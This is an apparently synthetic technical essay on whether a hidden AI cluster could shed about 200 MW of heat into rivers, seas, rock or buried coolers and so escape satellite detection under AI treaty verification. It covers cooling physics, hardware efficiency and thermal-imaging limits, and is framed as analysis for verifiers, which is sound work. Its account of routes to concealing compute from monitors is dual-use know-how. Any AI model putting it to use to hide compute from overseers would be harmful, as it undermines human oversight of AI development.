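# Rejecting hundreds of megawatts of AI waste heat without visible cooling plant

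## The heat of a large AI cluster and the plant that normally removes it

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones built for artificial intelligence hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together as one cluster, and some draw as much electricity as a city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat inside the building. Removing the heat takes a lot of outdoor machinery, which an analyst can usually identify and count in a good satellite photograph. The place where the heat ends up is called the *heat sink*, and at most AI data centers it is the open air. Rivers, the sea, groundwater and rock can also absorb heat, and an observer would look for different signs of each.

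### Why verifiers look for undeclared sites

Several proposed international agreements would limit the most powerful AI systems by controlling the chips that train them. Each side would declare its data centers and accept monitoring there, but that monitoring would miss undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) therefore list showing that no party has hidden data centers as a separate goal of verification. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026) call such facilities "dark compute" and treat detecting them as a critical problem for any agreement.

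The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China deal that starts by locating every existing AI chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5 percent of them, partly because giant data centers are so hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are less optimistic. They start from a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, and guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Even if the governments found 98.5 percent of that stock, about 300,000 chips would still be missing, enough for three hidden clusters of 100,000 each. Sales records alone will not be enough to find them, so somebody also has to look for the buildings that house them.

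The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to check from outside and required intrusive verification, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls. The same commentary considers limits on training compute comparatively easy to monitor because data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. Monitoring would be harder if that infrastructure were hidden.

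### From the chip to the open air

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Current warms the transistors and wires it passes through, and a data centre ships no product that carries energy away, as an aluminium smelter does. The light leaving through fibre-optic cables carries a negligible amount. Pumps, fans, lamps and power supplies also turn the electricity they use into heat. A facility's *heat load*, the heat it must remove each second, therefore nearly equals its electricity use, and engineers state both in megawatts (MW). This is true regardless of what the chips compute or what the building looks like.

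*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how the heat is usually removed. Liquid coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip, then leaves the server cabinet and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it to the equipment outdoors. Liquid is necessary because the chips sit so close together. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common cabinet in other data centers, and air is poor at removing that much heat from so small a space.

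The simplest outdoor machine is the *dry cooler*, a large radiator whose fans push outside air over tubes of warm liquid. It evaporates no water, but it cannot make the liquid colder than the air. A *chiller* can, because it is a refrigeration machine. Its refrigerant evaporates at low pressure, taking up heat, then condenses at higher pressure, releasing it (Barth, Menberg and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*). In an air-cooled chiller, fans blow outside air across the condenser. In a water-cooled chiller, a separate loop of water cools the condenser and carries the heat to a *cooling tower*. The tower sprays this water over a porous filling while a fan moves air through it, and the water that evaporates carries heat away.

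Refrigeration uses electricity, which adds to the heat the outdoor plant must shed. In the case studies that Barth and colleagues collected, air-cooled systems removed an average of 2.7 units of heat per unit of electricity over a year, and water-cooled systems removed 3.9.

### The heat balance and the standard case

One equation governs any fluid that carries heat away by getting warmer:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

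Q is the heat removed each second, in watts. ṁ is the mass flow of the fluid, in kilograms per second. The specific heat c is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree Celsius, about 4,190 joules for water and 1,005 for air. ΔT is the fluid's temperature rise. For a fixed heat load, the operator can move less of a given fluid by letting it warm more, as long as the product of ṁ and ΔT stays the same.

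The standard case here is a facility that must reject 200 MW continuously. The equation gives the flows below, except in the last row, which uses water's heat of evaporation, roughly 2.4 million joules per kilogram.

| What happens to the fluid | Flow needed for 200 MW |
|---|---|
| Water warms by 5 °C | 9.6 cubic metres per second |
| Water warms by 10 °C | 4.8 cubic metres per second |
| Air warms by 10 °C | about 16,600 cubic metres per second |
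| Water evaporates | about 0.08 cubic metres per second |

The airflow would fill six or seven Olympic swimming pools every second, which is why the machinery is so large. Evaporation needs very little water by comparison, which largely explains the appeal of cooling towers. A real tower uses more water than the table shows because operators must also replace some of the circulating water.

The standard case of 200 MW comes from Teague and colleagues, who examined a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of comparison. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and the rest of the servers and the network switches would bring the total close to 150 MW. They take 200 MW as a plausible high end if the cluster uses newer, denser hardware. Barth and colleagues put Manhattan's total installed cooling capacity at 10.6 GW, so the standard case is about one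 fiftieth of that at a single site.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is about this size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that its computers alone draw 237 MW and supply about 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so one newer chip can count as several. Epoch AI assumes by default that the whole facility at companies like Google needs at most 1.2 times the power of its computers, so the Omaha site would reject up to about 284 MW. In the standard case, the same ratio leaves 167 MW for computers, or about 140,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present average per megawatt.

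The average heat per unit of computing is falling quickly. Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, supplies 40,000 H100-equivalents from 79 MW. The third, which by Epoch AI's estimate opened at the end of June 2026, adds 111,000 from the same power, and a fifth is projected to supply about 400,000 in 2028. If the projection holds, heat per unit of computing will have fallen tenfold on this campus in four years. A 200 MW heat sink anywhere would then support ten times as much computing as it did in 2024.

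### Reading power from fans and towers

Nobody outside Google read the 237 MW off a meter. Epoch AI drew on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip data and a model of cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, turns these features into a cooling capacity per unit. Then:

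IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

Fan counts can indicate cooling capacity because an air-cooled condenser rejects heat in proportion to the air flowing through it, and the number of fans is a fair proxy for that flow. A cooling tower's capacity depends on its fill volume and airflow, both of which grow with the tower's size.

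One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their modelled capacity totals 210.5 MW. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 9.1 cubic metres per second. That flow corresponds to almost the same capacity under the industry's standard conversion, which is the same heat balance with the water cooling by about 5.6 °C. The seven towers beside this one building could therefore reject the heat of the standard case with a little capacity to spare.

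Yet Epoch AI puts the IT power of each building on the Omaha site at only 79 MW. Spare towers, or an allowance for hot days and later hardware, might explain some of the gap. Installed cooling capacity limits the heat a site can reject, but the actual load may be well below that limit.

The product specifications imply that true cooling capacity may be as little as half or as much as twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has done better in practice. The model's estimates nearly matched known cooling capacities in two comparisons, and where Epoch AI had some other reference value, the estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference data, so they are a lenient test. According to its further analysis, 80 percent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

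Barth and colleagues separately tested the general method. On a German research campus, their model overestimated the total capacity of 36 air-cooled chillers by 7.7 percent. For 596 cooling towers in Manhattan, the overestimate was 23 percent before they adjusted the model, and the individual errors added up to 48 percent of the true total. Errors partly cancel over many units, but a verifier interested in one building can't rely on that.

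Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment causes larger errors than miscounting it. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts Epoch AI's range for that site at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a very large cluster from a modest one.

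### Finding a site without a tip

At Omaha and Memphis, analysts already knew where to look. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through leads in company announcements, news, permits and databases, then checks satellite images. It estimates that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. A government hiding a site would publish none of those leads. The Federation of American Scientists' report expresses doubt that ordinary satellite photographs suit a search from scratch, and recommends them mainly for following construction at known locations.

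Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier gives some reason to think that a search could work. It sorts buildings in satellite images into data centers and other structures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Cooling equipment plausibly explains the dividing line. A 10 MW AI facility fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1 MW facility can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The standard case is twenty times the size of the 10 MW facility, which already stands out, so with ordinary cooling plant it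 should be easy to spot.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result rests on one analysis. A perfect hit rate above 10 MW also does not show how many factories and warehouses the program would wrongly flag across a whole country. More importantly, the result describes data centers whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state that tried could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

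### If the outdoor plant is absent

Some large data centers already have little visible cooling equipment for an analyst to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI excludes this design from the cooling model and expects it to become less workable as chips are packed more densely. It generally thinks that heat this concentrated requires outdoor cooling equipment, but it mentions in a note that hot water could instead be discharged into a river, which harms wildlife and falls under the Clean Water Act in the United States. Teague and colleagues doubt that cooling would limit a cluster on the seabed.

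Without cooling towers and fans, a data center might still show backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. But Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation, and many other industrial sites have substations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings and suggest that cooling may be the key difference. They also list infrared imaging, which detects heat and so does not depend on recognising cooling equipment.

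Without the usual cooling plant, the cluster must still release 200 MW of heat into water, rock or air for as long as it runs. Whether that is possible, and what a verifier could still find, depends on where the heat goes: a river, a sea, an aquifer, or the air through a buried cooler.

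## How the heat sink limits chip temperature, rack density and efficiency

Heat flows on its own only from something warmer to something cooler. A chip can therefore shed its heat into a river without refrigeration only if it is warmer than the river, and every piece of equipment between the two uses up part of the temperature difference. A cool sink leaves ample margin for these temperature drops, but if the sink is warm, the operator has to run the chips hotter, slow them down or pay for refrigeration.

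### The temperature chain

Suppose the sink is a body of water. A heat exchanger, in which thin metal plates separate two liquids, passes heat from the building's own facility water to the water of the sink. The cooled facility water flows to a *coolant distribution unit* (CDU), a second heat exchanger with pumps, where it cools the liquid that circulates through the cold plates on the chips. For the chips at the warm end of the loop, the temperatures add up as follows:

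chip temperature = sink temperature + approach at the sink + approach at the CDU + warming of the coolant + rise across the cold plate

The *approach temperature* of a heat exchanger is how much warmer the cooled liquid is when it leaves than the cooling medium is when it enters. A larger exchanger has a smaller approach. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) assumes that exchangers transfer 80 percent of the theoretically possible heat. If both liquids change temperature by 10 °C, that works out to an approach of 2.5 °C. At 70 percent, it would be a little over 4 °C.

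Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, already uses a cooling chain like this. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), its three linked loops carry away 8 to 28 MW of heat and end in a cooling tower. The standard case involves about seven times as much heat as Frontier's maximum.

The temperature rise across the cold plate, the last step in the chain, equals the chip's power multiplied by the plate's thermal resistance, in degrees per watt. Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, ran a liquid-cooled server with eight H100s on a 20 °C chilled-water loop, and the chips settled between 41 and 50 °C under full load. An H100's rated power is 700 watts, so the total thermal resistance between the loop and the chip was roughly 0.03 to 0.04 °C per watt.

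Those cold plates would not cool the hardware of 2026 adequately. The server maker 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists a version of Nvidia's new Rubin chip at 2,300 watts. At the same thermal resistance, it would run 70 to 100 °C above its cooling water. Nvidia has had to improve the plates, and its *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims full performance with coolant entering the rack at up to 45 °C and leaving at about 55 °C, but gives no chip temperature. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses a chip limit of 110 °C, but this is a simulation input and doesn't come from a manufacturer. The 45 °C coolant limit is therefore the firmest number available and a convenient one to work backwards from.

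GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the specification of a cluster of Rubin racks, gives a CDU approach of 4 °C. The table adds an assumed 4 °C at the sink.

| Point in the chain | With a sink at 25 °C | At the coolant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sink water enters the first exchanger | 25 °C | 37 °C |
| Facility water reaches the CDU | 29 °C | 41 °C |
| Coolant enters the rack | 33 °C | 45 °C |
| Coolant leaves the rack | 43 °C | 55 °C |

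A Rubin cluster could operate without refrigeration by rejecting its heat to any water cooler than about 37 °C, which includes nearly every river and sea. A 25 °C sink leaves a margin of 12 °C, which an operator could use to install smaller heat exchangers or run the chips cooler.

QCT (2025), another server maker, gives the same 45 °C limit for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. Operators often keep the coolant below this limit, and Zhang and colleagues take 30 °C as typical. If a future chip needed coolant at 30 °C, the same arithmetic would require a sink below 22 °C, and many rivers are warmer than that in summer. This could happen. According to Lenovo's water-cooling standards, the temperatures at which processors must be kept have fallen from the 80s to the 50s °C as their power has risen, though better cold plates have so far made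 up for it.

Where air is the heat sink, how cool a site can keep its coolant without chillers depends on the weather. Zhang and colleagues simulated 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find how warm the coolant must be for a site to run without chillers at least 99.5 percent of the year. With evaporative cooling, 33 °C was enough in every zone. Dry coolers needed 49 °C, slightly above Nvidia's limit, but 45 °C would be enough on 77 percent of the world's land. Evaporation or cool water therefore matters most in hot places.

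### What limits the rack and what limits the site

The liquid loop inside the rack limits *rack density*, the power per cabinet, while the heat sink limits how cool the coolant can get and how much heat the whole site can shed.

Dense racks would need impractically large volumes of air to cool them. GIGABYTE's specification allows a Rubin rack up to 240 kW. Removing that heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 20 cubic metres of air per second. The cabinet is roughly 0.6 metres wide and 2.3 metres tall, so the air would cross its front at about 14 metres per second, the speed of a near gale. For an ordinary 10 kW rack, the same calculation gives 0.6 metres per second. Water warming by 10 °C would carry away the 240 kW at a flow of under 6 litres per second. 2CRSi reports that no air-cooled version of Rubin exists and expects racks of 600 kW in 2027.

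None of this depends on the heat sink. In the standard case, 167 MW goes to computers, which could fill about 700 Rubin racks or about 17,000 racks of 10 kW each. The sink receives 200 MW either way. The Rubin racks hold about 50,000 Rubin chips and need a much smaller building and shorter network cables. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 MW to every 1,152 chips, which implies a similar total of 46,000.

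A verifier can't infer outdoor cooling equipment from rack density alone. High density forces the operator to bring liquid to the chip, but the outdoor equipment needed after that depends on the heat sink. Epoch AI's view that heat this concentrated needs outdoor equipment is sound if the heat is going into the air above the site. If the heat is going into another liquid, the heat exchanger can stand indoors.

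The two limits do meet at one point, which is the flow through the rack. Lenovo's product guide for the GB300 NVL72, a 135 kW rack with the upgraded Blackwell Ultra chip, lists the flow and pressure required at each coolant temperature:

| Coolant entering the rack | Required flow per rack | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 litres per minute | 2.3 psi |
| 30 °C | 71 litres per minute | 3.2 psi |
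| 35 °C | 89 litres per minute | 4.9 psi |
| 40 °C | 119 litres per minute | 8.5 psi |
| 45 °C | 177 litres per minute | 18.4 psi |

In every row, the flow multiplied by the gap between the entry temperature and 55 °C is almost the same, so Lenovo in effect requires the coolant to leave the rack no hotter than about 55 °C. Coolant entering at 25 °C can warm by 30 °C, while coolant entering at 45 °C can warm by only 10 °C, so three times as much must flow. A warm sink therefore uses up some of the capacity of the rack's pipes. A cooler sink frees that capacity, but it can't compensate for cold plates that are too poor for the rack's chips.

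### The heat that still goes into the room

Most racks described as liquid-cooled also heat the air around them, because drives, network plugs and power boards often have no cold plate. For the GB300 rack, Lenovo's guide and HPE both put the share of heat going to air at about 10 percent. Lenovo's interactive model of the same rack shows 18 kW going to air and 118 kW to liquid, or about 13 percent to air. Older designs release a much larger share to air. In Lenovo's chassis with eight H200s, an improved version of the H100, it is about 25 percent (2.4 of 9.5 kW). For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 100 percent liquid cooling, while 2CRSi says the liquid captures roughly 98 percent of the heat.

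For the 167 MW of computers in the standard case, that means about 42 MW of warm air with the H200 design, 17 to 22 MW with the GB300 and perhaps 3 MW with Rubin. Electrical equipment adds to it. Ko and colleagues compute the heat entering the room as

room heat = air share × computer power + losses in the backup power supply

and their example has a backup supply with 94 percent efficiency. Feeding 167 MW through it would lose nearly 11 MW. A 99 percent efficient supply, which Zhang and colleagues assume, would lose under 2 MW. So even with Rubin, the building needs some way to cool its air.

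The heat in a rack's exhaust air is the hardest to put into a warm sink, because removing it takes colder water. In one Lenovo design, the cold plates of an H200 rack run on water at 45 °C, while the radiator that cools the exhaust air at the back of the rack gets water at 17 °C. A river at 25 °C could serve the cold plates but could not supply that radiator without a chiller. However, Lenovo allows the GB300's computers to take in air at up to 35 °C, so an operator who accepted a hot room and bought large radiators might manage with the river alone.

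### PUE, and the losses it hides

Efficiency is usually measured by *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. The standard case assumes a PUE of 1.2. Zhang and colleagues calculate values between 1.07 and 1.19 for liquid cooling, depending on climate and coolant temperature, while Ko and colleagues get 1.25 for a warm-water design and 1.43 for an air-cooled one. Backup power supplies account for part of the difference. Of a 200 MW supply, 187 MW would be left for computers at a PUE of 1.07 and 160 MW at 1.25. These results all come from simulations of cooling by outside air, with or without evaporation. Using a river or the sea instead would save the electricity used by outdoor fans but add electricity for pumping, which can be calculated only from the depth and distance of the water.

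Pumping coolant through the racks takes very little power. The power required is the pressure drop times the flow, divided by the pump's efficiency. Based on Lenovo's figures, the useful pumping power for the GB300 rack is 16 watts at 25 °C and about 370 watts at 45 °C. Even at 45 °C, a pump with 60 percent efficiency would draw less than half a percent of the rack's power.

Fans inside the servers use far more electricity, which PUE counts as computer use rather than cooling. Roche (2024), in a presentation for Lenovo, compared two versions of a server built around the same board of eight B200s, a Blackwell chip. The air-cooled version draws 13,654 watts and the liquid-cooled one 11,632, and the fans account for nearly all of the difference. If a site full of the air-cooled version had a PUE of 1.20, a site with the liquid-cooled version could have a PUE of 1.41 and use the same total electricity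 for the same computing. PUE is therefore of little use to a verifier estimating hidden computing from electricity or heat unless the verifier also knows the type of server.

Warmer chips also use more power, because a transistor that is switched off still leaks a small current, which grows with temperature. *Heat* (2025) gives the leakage as proportional to T²e^(−b/T), where T is the absolute temperature and b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues measured one liquid-cooled server training a machine-learning model with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C, and found that its power rose by about 0.28 percent per degree. If that holds for a whole cluster, running the standard case's computers on coolant at 45 °C instead of 25 °C would add about 9 MW to their power use, all of which the sink would have to reject as heat.

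PUE doesn't show this loss either, because leakage raises the computers' own consumption. Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest PUE was often not the one with the lowest total electricity use. With evaporative cooling, total use was lowest at 31 °C in Hong Kong and at 21 °C in San Francisco. Evidence from one server is weak, and they note that nobody has shown how Rubin's power use changes at 45 °C. Still, the results suggest that a site on cool water may use less electricity than one with visible dry coolers in a hot climate, not counting the pumps.

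If a chip still gets too hot, it throttles, lowering its voltage and clock speed to prevent damage. One throttled chip can delay thousands of others when they train a model in step, because each step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) warns that such delays often cancel the energy savings from warmer water. Its warning concerns water at 18 to 25 °C, which is cold for a Rubin rack, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to Rubin racks than the specific temperatures are.

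Latif and colleagues compared liquid-cooled H100s, which ran at 41 to 50 °C, with air-cooled ones, which ran at 54 to 72 °C. In a two-hour stress test the cooler chips did 17 percent more work, most likely because they kept a higher clock speed. In eight real training jobs their average advantage was 0.3 percent, because the jobs did not push the chips hard enough for the extra 20 °C or so to matter much. The two servers' other processors also differed, which confounds the comparison of total server power more than that of H100 speed.

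### When the sink is too warm

If the sink is above the limit in the temperature chain, the operator needs a chiller, and the sink must take the chiller's electricity as heat too. If the *coefficient of performance* (COP) is the heat removed per unit of electricity, the total is

heat to the sink = heat load × (1 + 1/COP)

A fairly good chiller working across a modest temperature gap, with an assumed COP of 5, would need 40 MW of electricity to cool the standard case, and the sink would have to take 240 MW of heat. At the average COPs from the case studies mentioned earlier, the sink would have to take 251 MW with water-cooled systems (COP 3.9) and 274 MW with air-cooled ones (COP 2.7).

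If the heat sink is what limits the site, running the chiller reduces the computing load it can support. A stretch of river that can absorb only 200 MW would support a load of 167 MW with the chiller running, so the operator would lose a sixth of the computing and still pay for 200 MW of electricity.

A chiller's COP also depends on the temperature gap between the water it cools and the sink where it releases the heat. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) models COP as a function of the cooling unit's supply temperature. The thermodynamic limit on COP is the absolute temperature of the cold side divided by the gap. For a chiller that cools water to 20 °C, the limit is about 15 if it releases the heat at 40 °C and about 7 at 60 °C. Real machines reach only a fraction of this limit. If the sink warms up as the site runs, as rock around buried pipes can, the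 chiller uses more electricity and so adds more heat to the sink, which warms it further. Supplying warmer water narrows the gap, and Nvidia cites an industry estimate that each degree of warmer water from the chiller plant cuts cooling costs by about 4 percent.

The full 40 MW penalty should be rare for 2026 hardware. Cold plates that accept coolant at 45 °C need no chiller when the heat sink is ordinary river or sea water, and a small separate chiller can remove the heat in the room air. At a COP of 5, that chiller would use 4 MW of electricity to remove 20 MW of heat. The full penalty applies to a site whose servers need cold water throughout, or whose sink has become hotter than almost any natural water.

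### Would a hidden site have to use air-cooled hardware?

If concealment forced a state to use inferior hardware, the state would get less computing from each megawatt, and a verifier could worry less about a given heat sink. Parshall (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, which is about using electricity-grid data to find hidden clusters, mostly small ones of 16 to 2,048 chips. Parshall thinks newer chips would help an evader little, because the most efficient designs need liquid cooling, which requires specialised equipment instead of ordinary air conditioning.

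Air-cooled servers at first appear to need about twice as much power as liquid-cooled ones for the same computing capacity. An air-cooled DGX H100, Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s, is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per H100-equivalent. In practice it draws about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, since real jobs use some 80 percent of the rated power. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 NVL4, with four Blackwell chips, needs 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent.

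But the GB200 is a generation newer as well as liquid-cooled, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cooling. In a footnote, Parshall describes an air-cooled system of the same generation, the DGX B200. It has eight Blackwell chips, is rated at about 14.3 kW and has the computing power of about 18 H100s, which works out to about 0.79 kW per H100 equivalent.

| Server | Cooling | Rated power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 167 MW |
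|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | air | 1.28 kW | about 130,000 |
| DGX B200 | air | 0.79 kW | about 210,000 |
| GB200 NVL4 | liquid | 0.66 kW | about 250,000 |

Roughly four fifths of the apparent gap comes from the newer chip. Within the Blackwell generation, air cooling takes about 20 percent more power for the same computing. Similarly, Roche's air-cooled B200 server draws 17 percent more than its liquid-cooled counterpart, and the air-cooled H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 19 percent more on average. The true gap between the two Blackwell servers in the table may be slightly smaller than 20 percent, because HPE's specification shows the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL4 taking direct current from a separate power shelf, and the server's rating may leave out the losses in that shelf.

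The building's cooling can affect efficiency more than the server does. Parshall assumes that cooling adds 60 percent to the power use of a small air-cooled site, within a range of 30 to 110 percent. At 60 percent, a 200 MW total would leave 125 MW for computers, enough for about 157,000 H100-equivalents on B200 servers, a serious loss compared with 250,000. But this estimate assumes ordinary air conditioning, which would be a strange choice for a site that size.

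Rubin widens the gap again. By 2CRSi's figures, a Rubin chip does about 3.3 times as much low-precision arithmetic as a Blackwell Ultra, in a rack that draws 1.4 to 1.7 times as much power. That is roughly twice the computing per watt for running AI models, though the advantage in training may differ. Since Rubin comes only with liquid cooling, a state limited to air cooling would have to use the previous generation.

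A hidden 200 MW site is not limited to air cooling, because a state building at that scale has to install a purpose-made cooling system anyway, and pumps and CDUs are a modest addition to it. Parshall's point holds for 16 chips in the back of an office building, where a coolant loop would be expensive and out of place. A water sink also favours liquid-cooled hardware, because cold plates accept facility water at about 41 °C, whereas the air-cooled server in the test by Latif and colleagues used water chilled to 20 °C. A verifier estimating how much computing a river or an aquifer could support should therefore assume the best liquid-cooled hardware the state can get.

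## What thermal sensors can detect from a distance

A cluster that sends its heat into water or rock, or out through a buried cooler, has no visible rows of fans for an analyst to count. But its 200 MW of heat still warms something, and every surface gives off more infrared light as it gets warmer, so a satellite with an infrared camera can look for the warmth itself. Whether it finds any depends mostly on how far the heat has spread by the time it reaches a surface the camera can see.

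### From infrared light to temperature

An infrared camera records how much infrared light arrives from each patch of ground, and software converts the brightness into a temperature. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) describes the result as a bulk measure of the radiative temperature of the surfaces in view. The camera detects only the outermost layer, such as the roof sheeting on a building or the top fraction of a millimetre of water on a lake. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use, so the warm air leaving a dry cooler hardly registers, although the cooler's metal coils and casing do.

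A temperature is not yet a heat flow. For heat that leaves through a surface, the two are related by

heat flow = h × A × ΔT

where A is the area of the warm surface, ΔT is how much warmer it is than it would otherwise be, and h is the heat that each square metre loses per degree. At 15 °C, radiation contributes about 5.4 watts to h. Wind usually adds more than that, so 15 watts is a reasonable round figure for open ground. With that value, 200 MW could keep 1.3 square kilometres of ground 10 °C warmer than normal, or 13 square kilometres 1 °C warmer. The first patch would be obvious in a thermal image, while the second could pass for a dry field.

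The satellite measures ΔT. It can measure A only if its pixels are small enough, and it can't measure h, which changes with the wind. The equation also leaves out heat that leaves another way. If a water pipe carries 200 MW out of a hall, the roof above may be no warmer than that of an unheated building.

Sunlight makes thermal detection harder by day. A heat load of 200 MW spread over one square kilometre is 200 watts per square metre, about a fifth of strong midday sunshine. Neighbouring roofs and fields absorb different shares of that sunshine, so their temperatures can easily differ by more than 10 °C even without machinery. These differences shrink at night, which makes a surface that stays warm until dawn easier to detect.

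### A small warm area in a large pixel

Each pixel gives one temperature for everything inside it. When a warm patch fills only part of a pixel, the cooler ground around it dilutes the signal:

pixel contrast ≈ f × ΔT

Here f is the fraction of the pixel that the patch fills. The table shows how a patch 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would look at three pixel sizes, assuming the patch falls within a single pixel if it is small enough to fit.

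| Warm patch | In 3.5 m pixels | In 100 m pixels | In 500 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m × 2 m | 3.3 °C | 0.004 °C | under 0.001 °C |
| 10 m × 10 m | 10 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.004 °C |
| 50 m × 50 m | 10 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 100 m × 100 m | 10 °C | 10 °C | 0.4 °C |

The formula is approximate because brightness rises faster than temperature. Near room temperature, one extra degree brightens a surface by about 1.5 percent at a wavelength of 11 micrometres and by about 4 percent at 4 micrometres. A small, very hot object therefore contributes somewhat more than the formula predicts, especially at the shorter wavelength. The error is minor for surfaces only a few degrees warmer than their surroundings.

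The seven cooling towers described earlier, beside one of Google's Omaha buildings, have fourteen fans whose openings total about 330 square metres. If the openings looked 10 °C warmer than the ground and all lay in one 100-metre pixel, dilution would reduce the difference to 0.33 °C across that pixel. With 3.5-metre pixels, each opening would cover the area of about two pixels, and an analyst could see the row of towers and tell which fans were running.

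The formula also gives the smallest patch a camera can detect. Suppose an analyst needs a contrast of 2 °C to trust a detection, and the patch is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. The patch must then fill a fifth of a pixel, which is 2,000 square metres if pixels are 100 metres wide and under 3 square metres if they are 3.5 metres wide.

### Which satellites can do this now

Landsat 8, a US government Earth-observation satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide. The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company whose HotSat satellites have pixels 3.5 metres wide, so about 800 of them fit into one Landsat pixel.

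For more than two years, nobody could buy a new image of that kind. HotSat-1 went into orbit in June 2023 and failed about six months into its mission, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's catalogue entry, *HOTSAT-2*, lists it as operational. Commercial service began at the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-3 returned its first images on December 7, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). HotSat-2 entered commercial service about seven weeks after its first images, so at the same pace HotSat-3's images will go on sale early in 2027.

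Other companies fly thermal cameras too. Hydrosat launched one called VanZyl-2 in June 2025, mainly to monitor drought and crops (Oxford, 2025, *Muon Space Expands Earth Imaging Capabilities with Launch of Hydrosat Thermal Mission*). Intelligence agencies may have better cameras, but they do not publish the specifications.

Small pixels don't help if the camera can't distinguish similar temperatures. SmallSat News (2023) gave HotSat-1's sensitivity as less than 2 °C, which is ample for detecting a running chiller but poor for detecting a river that has warmed by half a degree. Averaging pixels reduces random noise by the square root of their number. Over a patch 100 metres square, with some 800 pixels, a random error of 2 °C would shrink to less than 0.1 °C. Averaging doesn't reduce errors from calibration or the atmosphere, because they affect all the pixels alike.

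Cloud blocks infrared light completely. Landsat 8 passes over the same spot every 16 days, about 23 times a year. If cloud hid the site 60 percent of the time, an analyst would get around nine clear views a year, nearly all in mid-morning, since Landsat takes night images only on request. HotSat-2 is better timed for night images because its orbit crosses the equator northbound at noon, local time, and passes over the night side around midnight.

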